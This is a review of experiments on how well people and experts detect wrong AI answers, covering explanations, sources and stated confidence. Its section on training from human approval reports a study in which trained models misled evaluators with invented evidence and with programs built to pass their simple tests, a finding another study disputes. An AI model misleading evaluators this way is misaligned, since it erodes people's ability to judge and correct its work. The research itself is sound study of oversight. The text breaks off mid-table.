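Conditions in the experiment were favourable in some ways, because the researchers left out articles for which a participant didn't appear to have used the supporting material, and replaced participants who had skipped too much of it. Ordinary users can ignore the sources. The wrong answers were also artificial. The AI's original answers were all correct, so the researchers asked it for plausible wrong ones and edited them to look like the rest. Judging a single fact was easier than judging a list or summary. Participants were also less confident about lists and summaries, so they seem to have known when the task was hard.

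### Experts who check an AI's work

Experts might tell correct AI answers from wrong ones better than the public does, because they can compare the answers with what they know. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this with an AI that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, rated how much they agreed, and could change their own score.

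The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with ones that differed by at least two points. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had planted errors. The analysis compared 26 planted errors with 80 scores counted as correct because they were within a point of the reference score. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as rejecting a score, the experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.13. The AUC of their agreement ratings was 0.77.

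This is far better than the lay participants did when they judged answers to exam and trivia questions from explanations, and somewhat worse than B. The experts often missed even large errors. On a five-point scale, they caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. A four-point error means that a video deserving the lowest score got the highest, or the reverse.

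About a quarter of the scores in the analysis were wrong. If only 5% had been wrong, about four in five of the same experts' objections would have been to correct scores.

The experts changed 21% of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad output without changing their own rating. But the experts gave their scores before seeing the AI's, so one who spotted a planted error could reject it by keeping her own score. Where the AI was correct, reluctance to revise may have kept some experts from correcting scores that were off. On the scores without planted errors, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. Part of that improvement may come from practice, which the study can't rule out because no group scored the videos twice without the AI.

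The reference scores used to judge correctness are also open to some doubt. One researcher decided on them after reading the AI's comments, and the experts' own scores agreed only moderately with each other. Using averages of the experts' original scores instead hardly changed the AUC, so the main result doesn't seem to depend on which scores are used.

In a much larger experiment on grading, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. They randomly told each teacher either that a colleague had proposed the grade or that an AI had. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the proposed grade was too harsh (a fair grade was 8), and the others saw only one, so it was too lenient (a fair grade was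 2).

When the proposed grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were further from the fair grade if they believed the proposal came from an AI. The average distance was 1.59 points with the AI label and 1.39 points with the human label, a difference of about 14%. The study's headline figure of 22% comes from a regression that estimated the label's effect at 0.30 points. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

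Either way, teachers who received a harsh grade corrected only about half of the three-point error, even though the list made the fair grade easy to work out. Some may have kept the grade low for other reasons, such as thinking the student's one mistake was serious. That can't explain the effect of the label, since the exercises were the same.

Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers' belief that the algorithm was able and responsible. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because teachers rated the grader after they had chosen their own grade, and on average they rated the AI less favourably than the human colleague, even when its grade was too harsh.

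Every proposed grade was wrong, so the experiment can't show how well teachers tell correct grades from wrong ones. The AI label may have made harsh errors harder to notice, or it may have made teachers readier to accept harsh AI grades in general, including deserved ones. The teaching-video experts also did worse on harsh errors, catching 40% of the planted scores that were too low and 51% of those that were too high. There were only 17 and 9 such errors, so the difference may be chance, but it is consistent with people questioning a strict AI less than a generous one.

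### Comparing the results

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* notes that acceptance rates alone don't make it obvious who is best at telling correct answers from wrong ones, so the table adds d′, calculated from each study's averages. The table also includes two earlier results on yes-or-no judgements, one by Schemmer and colleagues and one by Berger and colleagues. Both cover only cases where the person and the AI disagreed.

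| Study | What people judged | AI accuracy in the test | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Surprising facts, with an explanation | 50% | 71% | 80% | −0.29 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Hotel reviews, disagreements only | 50% | 30% | 28% | 0.04 |
| Steyvers and colleagues, final answers | Exam questions, with an explanation | about 50% | 86% | 78% | 0.29 |
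| Steyvers and colleagues, stated trust | Exam and trivia questions, with an explanation | 50–63% | – | – | 0.32–0.37 (AUC 0.59–0.60) |
| Berger and colleagues | Ten datasets, disagreements only | 77% | 34% | 20% | 0.43 |
| Dong and colleagues | Scores for teaching videos, judged by experts | 75% | 90% | 56% | 1.13 (AUC 0.77) |
| *To Believe or Not To Believe* | Facts from articles, with an AI explanation | 70% | 98% | 60% | 1.83 |
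| *To Believe or Not To Believe* | Facts from articles, with matching paragraphs | 70% | 84% | 19% | 1.87 |
| *To Believe or Not To Believe* | Facts from articles, with the whole article | 70% | 91% | 26% | 1.97 |

The rates of accepting wrong answers range from 19% to 80%, but they are a poor measure of how well people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The participants who read an AI's explanation of an article accepted 60% of the wrong answers, more than the teaching-video experts did, but they also accepted nearly all of the correct ones.

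Small differences in d′ mean little here because the tasks differ and averaging over people with different biases tends to lower the figure. Leaving out cases of agreement makes discrimination look worse, because it removes the easy cases in which a person who knows the answer accepts a correct one. Researchers had also asked an AI to produce most of the wrong answers to factual questions. The gap between values near zero and values near 2 is too large for these details to explain, but the table doesn't show which feature of the tasks is responsible.

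### How far prior knowledge explains the differences

Prior knowledge could account for much of the range. In the calculation for Theta, people never judge the AI's responses. They either go by their own belief or follow the AI. With two possible answers, the gap between their acceptance rates is then

correct-acceptance rate − false-acceptance rate = *q* × (2*p* − 1)

The gap is positive only if their own beliefs are right more than half the time. The next table keeps *q* at 0.57, the value estimated for Theta, and varies *p*.

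| Own accuracy (*p*) | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 67% | 75% | −0.24 |
| 50% | 71% | 71% | 0 |
| 70% | 83% | 60% | 0.70 |
| 90% | 94% | 48% | 1.62 |

So people may have reached a d′ of 0.70 by already knowing some of the right answers, without noticing anything suspicious in the wrong ones. The same could be true of the teaching-video experts, who had already scored every video themselves. A planted score four points from the truth was likely to be far from their own score too, which may be why they caught more of the larger errors.

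Knowledge of the subject isn't always necessary, however. The participants who judged facts from research articles were members of the public, and their d′ was close to 2. They were given the article, three paragraphs from it, or an explanation that an AI had written from it. By contrast, the explanations of exam answers weren't based on any source text, and most of their readers lacked specialist knowledge. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge get about 35% of such questions right, compared with 25% for guessing.

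There is less direct evidence on whether knowing a subject helps people tell correct AI answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on each of ten subjects, then compared those who expected to get more than half the questions right with those who expected less. For GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.600 for the more confident group and 0.579 for the other, with no evidence of a real difference. The two groups' calibration was almost identical, and the results for PaLM 2 were similar. But the study measured how knowledgeable people thought they were, which can be quite different from what they know, as with Yates's basketball forecasters. An experiment that measured each participant's unaided accuracy on the same questions would be more informative.

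Professional training doesn't guarantee that people can tell correct AI answers from wrong ones. DHInsights, a trade publication, reports on experiments in which an AI wrongly labelled some fictitious patients as less sensitive to a treatment than others. Doctors' judgements of the treatment followed the labels even after they had seen contrary evidence, and the doctors were no better at noticing the mistake than lay people in an earlier study. Medical knowledge was probably of little use because the patients were fictitious, and the doctors had to learn from the results as anyone else would.

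Radiologists reading real images have relevant knowledge, but they may combine it badly with the AI's predictions. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average, although information about the case that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. If the AI's prediction and the radiologist's judgment rest partly on the same image, they will often be wrong together, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

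Familiarity with technology, as distinct from knowledge of the subject, may not help people tell correct AI answers from wrong ones. In the grading experiment, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade were younger, had postgraduate degrees or described themselves as confident with technology. They may have had a higher opinion of AI in general. Since the experiment included no correct grades, it can't show whether they were worse at recognizing errors or only more willing to accept an AI's grades.

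Even professionals can lack the specific knowledge they need to judge an AI's answer. One of the teaching videos placed DNA replication in the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they didn't know enough about the subject to judge it. The AI caught the mistake. If it had praised the video's accuracy instead, the experts' teaching experience would have given them little reason to object.

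## Do explanations help people spot wrong answers?

An explanation can expose an error, for example when one of its steps is plainly false. It can also persuade the user to accept the answer whether or not it is right. In signal detection terms, exposing errors raises d′, while persuasion lowers *c*.

B accepts 72 of the 80 correct answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. If explanations reveal mistakes in 4 of the wrong answers he would have accepted, he makes 88 correct judgements instead of 84, and his d′ rises from 1.53 to 2.12. If the explanations instead only make every answer look half a standard deviation better, he accepts 77 correct answers and 12 wrong ones, and his d′ stays the same. He still makes 85 correct judgements, one more than without explanations, so an experimenter who measured only accuracy would think the explanations had helped him tell correct answers from wrong ones.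 If half the answers were wrong, the same explanations would reduce his correct judgements from 75 to 68 in 100.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI alone did better than both the person and the best team. Anything that makes people accept more advice from such an AI will tend to improve their results. They therefore ran experiments on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations didn't add to the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was right.

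### Five ways to present the same answer

Chatbots explain their answers in fluent prose, and some also show users a reasoning trace, the text they generate before answering. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1. Four of the answers were wrong. The participants were high-school graduates, who had studied these subjects but would struggle to solve the problems themselves. They said whether they thought each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every right judgement.

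The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the solution only, with no explanation
- the model's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace, written by a second model
- a supporting explanation, by a model with instructions to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't
- a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against the answer

The table shows the results. The values of d′ and *c* are arithmetic from the two acceptance rates.

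| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (solution only) | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

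Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations really improved people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, and that traces and supporting explanations were persuasive but not informative. Their figures don't support this. People who saw a trace told correct answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw both sides, but they accepted more wrong answers because they were more willing to accept answers in general. The two-sided explanation barely changed this willingness, measured by *c*, compared with showing only the solution.

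Palod and colleagues also describe the two-sided explanation as the only one that reduced false trust below the solution-only level, but every kind of explanation did so. Nor was it the only one with which people accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. The summary did the same, and so, by a hair, did the trace. (Another table in the paper gives slightly different rates for four of the conditions, but using them changes d′ by less than 0.1.)

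Compared with the solution alone, the supporting explanation raised acceptance of correct answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by only 4. Of the explanations, it comes closest to persuading people whether or not the answer is right, but the larger increase for correct answers suggests it also helped people tell the two apart. Perhaps it is harder to write a convincing argument for a wrong answer to a physics problem than for a right one.

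Whether a trace or a two-sided explanation is more useful depends on the base rate and the stakes. If the acceptance rates carried over to the running example, where 80 of 100 answers are correct, a user with traces would make about 69 correct judgements and a user with two-sided explanations about 65. The first would accept 11 wrong answers and the second 9. The two-sided explanation would be the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer were more than about four times as bad as rejecting a correct one. (Both users would do better still by accepting everything, if the two mistakes were equally bad.)

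All of these differences are uncertain. Palod and colleagues write that traces and supporting explanations "significantly" increased false trust, but they give no significance tests with their main results. Each condition has only about 100 judgements of correct answers and 100 of wrong ones. Even assuming those judgements are independent, a difference in d′ between two conditions has a standard error of about 0.25. The largest gap from the solution-only condition is 0.42, which falls short of the usual standard for significance. Detecting a true difference of 0.38, the gap for two-sided explanations, would take roughly 90 people per condition. The difference in *c* between traces and two-sided explanations could also be chance. The study gives some reason to think that several kinds of explanation help a little, but its results are too uncertain to rank them.

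### What readers knew and what they found helpful

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution at once, might solve the problem with more time, or couldn't solve it. The next table shows the share of correct judgements for each group, with false trust in brackets.

| Shown with the answer | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (solution only) | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
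| Supporting explanation | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

People who knew the answer at once did best without an explanation. The two-sided explanation was most useful to those who thought they might solve the problem. Among people who couldn't solve it, the trace did slightly better than the two-sided explanation on both measures. The differences in the first column deserve little weight because few participants knew an answer at once. Scores of 61.5% and 76.9% would result from 8 and 10 correct judgements out of 13.

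After each judgement, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the supporting explanations but only 56.5% of the traces. This is odd, because the trace is the only one of the four that the model produced while working out its answer, and a different model wrote the supporting explanations afterwards.

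Participants called the trace helpful for 62 of 100 correct answers and 51 of 100 wrong ones (all counts here are reconstructed from the reported percentages), so finding it helpful was only a weak sign that the answer was right. But whether they found a trace helpful was closely tied to whether they accepted the answer. They accepted 43 of the 51 wrong answers whose traces they found helpful and only 11 of the other 49. With two-sided explanations, they accepted a little under half of the wrong answers when they found the explanation helpful and exactly half when they didn't.

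This might mean that people are persuaded by a trace that seems clear but not by a clear account of both sides. The order of the questions could also explain the result, because participants rated helpfulness after deciding whether the answer was correct. Someone who had just rejected an answer may have been unwilling to call the reasoning behind it helpful.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

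A larger experiment separated the effect of explanations from that of links to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight yes-or-no style factual questions with responses from Theta, the fictitious AI that Chen and colleagues later used. Half of the responses were wrong. Each response came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither, and every participant saw all the combinations. The last two columns below are calculations of how often people would choose the right answer if the AI were right half the time, as in the experiment, or 80% of the time.

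| Shown with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ | Right if AI is 50% accurate | Right if AI is 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 44.5% | 58% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 47.7% | 66% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 52.6% | 65% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 51.5% | 69% |

The negative values are probably due to the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues used questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible than the right one.

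Explanations made people agree more with both correct and wrong answers. The increase was somewhat larger for correct answers, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. Sources helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones, because they increased agreement with correct answers and reduced it with wrong ones, and this difference was significant.

People's ratings fit this reading. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants scored how well each response justified its answer. Responses with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was correct and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, whether or not the answer was right.

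Even so, explanations are not necessarily bad for users. The last column shows that with an AI that is right 80% of the time, people would do about as well with explanations as with sources, because accepting more answers would mostly mean accepting more correct ones. This assumes they accept correct and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment.

Sources had a modest effect, perhaps because people seldom opened them. Participants clicked on a source in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never did. When the AI's answer was wrong, those who clicked got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may be because more careful people clicked more often. Clicking was slightly less common when the response also had an explanation (*p* = 0.086), so explanations may discourage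 people from checking as well as persuade them directly.

The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support their statements, and Kim and colleagues suspect that bad links could make people trust wrong answers more.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with contradictory explanations, either missing the contradiction or ignoring it, and with 83.3% of those that came with consistent ones. Because only three questions had contradictory explanations, some of this difference could come from the questions themselves. None of the explanations for correct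 answers contained a contradiction, so rejecting every contradictory response would have caused no mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, contradictions did not indicate which answers were wrong.

Kim and colleagues had first watched 16 people answer questions with the real ChatGPT. When ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of 13 cases. They could then ask it to explain step by step or challenge its answer, but this second round changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases. Participants reached the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT in 11 cases, and in 7 of those they had checked a source.

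### When an explanation can be checked

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld) argues that an explanation helps people decide whether to accept an AI's answer only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In their example, an AI claims that a maze has a path from its entrance to its exit. A person would need a long time to confirm this by searching, but if the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science also take much longer to solve than to check.

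The check can confirm that there is a way through, but it can't rule one out. A path that crosses a wall shows that the explanation is bad, but another path may still exist. The same drawing can also be much less useful if the question changes slightly. If the person wants to know which of three exits is nearest, a valid path to one exit gives her little information about the other two. Fok and Weld expect that she would need to see the shortest path to each.

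The same distinction applies to text. Suppose an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. A reader can check the answer from that sentence alone. Now suppose an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that most influenced that label, such as praise for the special effects. The review goes on to call the film terrible. The highlights accurately show what influenced the AI, but a reader who looks only at them will accept a wrong answer.

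For a single decision, Fok and Weld therefore think it matters less whether an explanation is *faithful* (reflects how the AI reached its answer) than whether people can check it. An explanation can contain a proof without being faithful, and a faithful one may be impossible to check, for example if it consists of the thousands of numbers inside a model. Many users don't distinguish the two qualities. Nine of the 16 people Kim and colleagues watched took ChatGPT's explanations as at least partly an account of how it had reached its answers, though nobody can confirm that by reading them.

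If users could easily verify every answer, even a poor AI would be worth consulting. Fok and Weld imagine someone who gets 50% of a set of questions right alone and uses an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she can use those answers and answer the rest herself, raising her score to 55%.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld classify 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification. In all five tasks where it did, the person and the AI together outperformed either one alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they did so even without explanations. However, Fok and Weld made the classification themselves after the results were known, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they classify written arguments about multiple-choice questions on long texts as verifiable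 where people could interact with the AI, but as unverifiable in a study where they couldn't.

Whether someone can verify an answer also depends on what they know. Fok and Weld draw on older research on group problem solving, which found that a member who can't solve a problem must still know enough to recognize a correct solution. A worked solution to an integral is easy to check if you remember integration by parts, but otherwise it only looks impressive. This could explain why, in Palod and colleagues' study, participants who thought they might solve a problem gained more from every kind of explanation except the summary than those who knew they couldn't. The summary may have left out the steps they needed to check. In the experiment on research articles described earlier, people reached a d′ of 1.83 with an AI's explanation, almost as high as with the article itself. They only had to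 match a fact to a description of the text, which most readers can do.

Checking an explanation for contradictions takes less knowledge. Anyone who divides 213 by 430 can see that the explanation about Brazil doesn't support its answer. But this check is one-sided too, because a wrong answer can come with a consistent explanation. If the explanation had given a false population of 300 million, it would have been consistent and the answer would still have been wrong.

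### Training on human approval

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their output, which could make persuasive errors more common. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to produce responses that the second scores highly. A convincing wrong answer can score as highly as a right one. Palod and colleagues suspect this is why their supporting explanations were persuasive, although they didn't test it.

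Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judged a model's output before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,800 words) and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could see the passage but had only three minutes, too little time to read it carefully. In the other task, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it.

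Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other with a reward based on general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, they had no large set of human judgements. They had noticed that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, so they instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

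Training hardly changed how often the models were correct, but it changed people's judgements a great deal:

| | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after | Change in share of outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
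| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The figures suggest that evaluators became worse at telling right from wrong, not just readier to accept everything. A general readiness to accept would have raised acceptance of both correct and wrong outputs. If the models' accuracy stayed the same, accepting more correct outputs would reduce the share of mistaken judgements, and accepting more wrong ones would increase it. In programming, acceptances and mistakes both rose by about 14 points, so almost all the extra acceptances must have been of wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, mistakes rose by almost 16 points and acceptances by only 6, which implies that evaluators also rejected more correct answers than before.

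Effort doesn't seem to explain the change. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

Training removed useful signs that an answer was wrong. Before training, the model's argument for a wrong answer might start by supporting one option and end by supporting the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and included invented evidence, such as statistics, that evaluators found more convincing. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training some passed all of the evaluator's tests. The programs also had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, which made them harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on the tests.

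Other researchers dispute what this finding implies about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They call their evidence partial, but think the bugs alone are serious enough to cast doubt on the original conclusions.

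Their objection is more about why the models became misleading than whether they did. The human evaluators did accept many more wrong outputs after training. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained directly on correctness misled people far less often, so a poor reward was probably at least part of the cause. The experiment still shows that training can make a model's errors harder to recognize without making the model more accurate. It is weak evidence that developers' usual methods have this effect, particularly because the models were small and dated from 2023.

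## Can the AI's stated confidence help?

A chatbot can state how confident it is in an answer, as a percentage, a label such as "high" or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". This helps users catch errors only if the AI states higher confidence in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Like a user's trust, the AI's stated confidence can be measured for both calibration and discrimination.

Suppose the AI in the running example sorts its 100 answers into three groups and gives each group one confidence figure. The table compares four sets of figures for the same answers.

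| | Top group (48 of 50 correct) | Middle group (24 of 30 correct) | Bottom group (8 of 20 correct) | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.825 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.825 |
| Underconfident | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.825 |
| Same for every answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

The overconfident and underconfident figures are *strictly increasing rescalings* of the calibrated ones, which means that the higher of two figures always stays higher. Such a rescaling can change the ECE but never the AUC, as when all of C's ratings were 0.2 below B's. (The last row is the same as A's ratings.)

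A user with no other information can't separate the answers better than the AI's figures do. She can accept only the top group, for example, but she can't pick out its 2 wrong answers, because all 50 carry the same figure. She can easily do worse. If she trusts the top and middle groups equally, she separates the answers exactly as B does, with an AUC of 0.75. To beat 0.825, she has to notice something herself. (If an AI's confidence is higher for its wrong answers, people can learn to read it in reverse, according to *Learning to Trust* (2026).)

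Calibration still matters to a user who takes the figures at face value, as it did for C. With the same losses for checking as earlier, she accepts the top group and checks the bottom one if the figures are calibrated, and her total loss is 60 whatever she does with the middle group. She loses 100 if the figures are overconfident, because she accepts everything, or if they are underconfident, because she checks everything.

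As with weather forecasts, poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. Li and Steyvers note in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) that improving discrimination typically requires changing the model's architecture or training.

### Confident wording and longer explanations

After their experiment with default explanations, Steyvers and colleagues ran another with 179 people to see how wording and length affect trust. They used explanations worded as if the model were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer, and at three lengths. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations and 24 to 34 for the short ones. The briefest version gave only the answer and the level of confidence in about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

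People's trust closely followed the wording and also rose with the length of the explanation. But longer explanations didn't help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. The Bayes factor for this difference was 0.23, so the data are about four times as likely if length has no effect on AUC as if it has one.

Both values are below the 0.59 to 0.60 that people achieved with default explanations, probably because the researchers balanced the wordings across questions regardless of the model's confidence. An explanation might begin "I am not sure" even when the model gave its answer a very high probability, so people who believed the wording were relying on something unrelated to the model's confidence.

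The researchers reused the same data to estimate the effect of informative wording. They set two cut-offs on the model's internal confidence and kept only the judgements where the wording happened to fit, such as "not sure" for an answer below the lower cut-off. Since the three wordings appeared about equally often, this would leave roughly a third of the judgements. For all three models, people's trust in this subset was better calibrated than with default explanations, and it better separated correct answers from wrong ones.

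However, this was a simulation, so no participant saw a series of explanations whose wording consistently matched the model's confidence. People who did might learn to rely on the wording more, or they might stop noticing the same few phrases. The researchers also optimized the cut-offs, although they report that the results didn't depend much on the exact settings.

Developers can probably make an AI's wording match its confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes software that rewrites answers to express a calibrated confidence, and reports rank correlations above 0.9 between the confidence and the wording. These correlations describe only the text, and readers may still respond to it in different ways.

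Training on human approval may be one reason default explanations sound more confident than the model's internal probabilities warrant. Another reason, Steyvers and colleagues suggest, is that once a model has given an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

### Why users need something else to go on

Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate when the model's wording matched its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues explain that people could better recognize when the model was likely to be wrong but didn't know enough to improve on its answer.

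Participants had little to gain by overriding the model. If a model picks the most likely of four options and its confidence is calibrated, even its least certain choice has at least a 25% chance of being correct, so a reader who can only guess would gain nothing by overriding it. Even someone who gets 35% right, as crowd workers do, would gain only where the model's chance was lower than that, and the experiment included relatively few questions on which its confidence was below 40%. If participants could have looked answers up, they could have used the matched wording to decide which ones to look up first.

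In the first experiment in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people used a machine-learning model to help them guess whether individuals in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Some participants saw a well-calibrated confidence figure for each case, such as the model being right 8 times out of 10 on similar people. The figures helped people trust the model more in cases where it was more reliable, but this alone wasn't enough to make their decisions more accurate.

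Zhang and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on whether the person has knowledge that makes up for the AI's errors. They tried to give some participants an advantage by training a second model without data on marital status, which the participants could see. But the second model was right 83% of the time and the full model 84%, so knowing marital status improved accuracy little, at least for the model.

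Li and Steyvers worked out how much a user can gain when she does have some ability of her own. Let *p* be her accuracy alone and *a* the AI's. Let *d* be the distance between the AI's average confidence when it is right and when it is wrong, in standard deviations (the AI's own d′, measured on a log-odds scale). If she follows the AI whenever its confidence implies a better chance than her own, then

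joint accuracy = *p* × [*a*Φ(*r*) + (1 − *a*)Φ(*r* + *d*)] + *a* × [1 − Φ(*r*)]

with *r* = [logit(*p*) − logit(*a*)]/*d* − *d*/2

Here logit(*x*) is ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)], and Φ, the inverse of *z*, converts a position on the normal curve into a proportion. Φ(*r*) is the share of the AI's correct answers that she rejects because its confidence is too low, and Φ(*r* + *d*) is the corresponding share of its wrong answers. The first part of the sum covers cases where she uses her own answer, and the second covers the correct AI answers she accepts.

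A less accurate AI can be more useful if its confidence shows which of its answers are correct. Suppose a person working alone is right 57% of the time. If an AI is right only 55% of the time but its confidence perfectly separates its correct answers from its wrong ones, she can accept the 55 correct answers out of 100 and answer the other 45 herself, getting about 26 of them right, for a total of about 81. If another AI is right 66% of the time but its confidence is uninformative, the best she can do is accept every answer and get 66 right.

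Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, who watched an animation of coloured dots and said which of four colours was most common. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could change their own answer. Each person worked with one of five AIs for 100 trials. The predictions below are calculated from the formula using only each group's average accuracy.

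| AI's accuracy | AUC of AI's confidence | People alone | Predicted with AI | Observed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 75% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People did better with the AI that was 55% accurate than with three of the four more accurate AIs. For someone who is right 55% of the time alone, the formula implies that raising the AUC from 0.5 to 0.76 helps as much as raising the AI's accuracy from 66% to 71%.

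The conditions favored this result. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn what the confidence figures meant, and an AUC of 0.99 is higher than the language models discussed below have achieved. The formula also assumes that the person is equally likely to be right whether or not the AI is. If the same cases are hard for both, the person's own answer is less reliable when the AI's confidence is low. Li and Steyvers also find that the more accurate AI is always better for someone who is only guessing, which fits the exam-question results.

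### Confidence that is too high, too low or backwards

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied an AI's average stated confidence while keeping its accuracy at 70%. They asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, a task people get right about 65% of the time without help. The AI's confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group, and the confidence it stated for each answer was within 15 points of that average.

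| | 60% average confidence | 70% | 80% |
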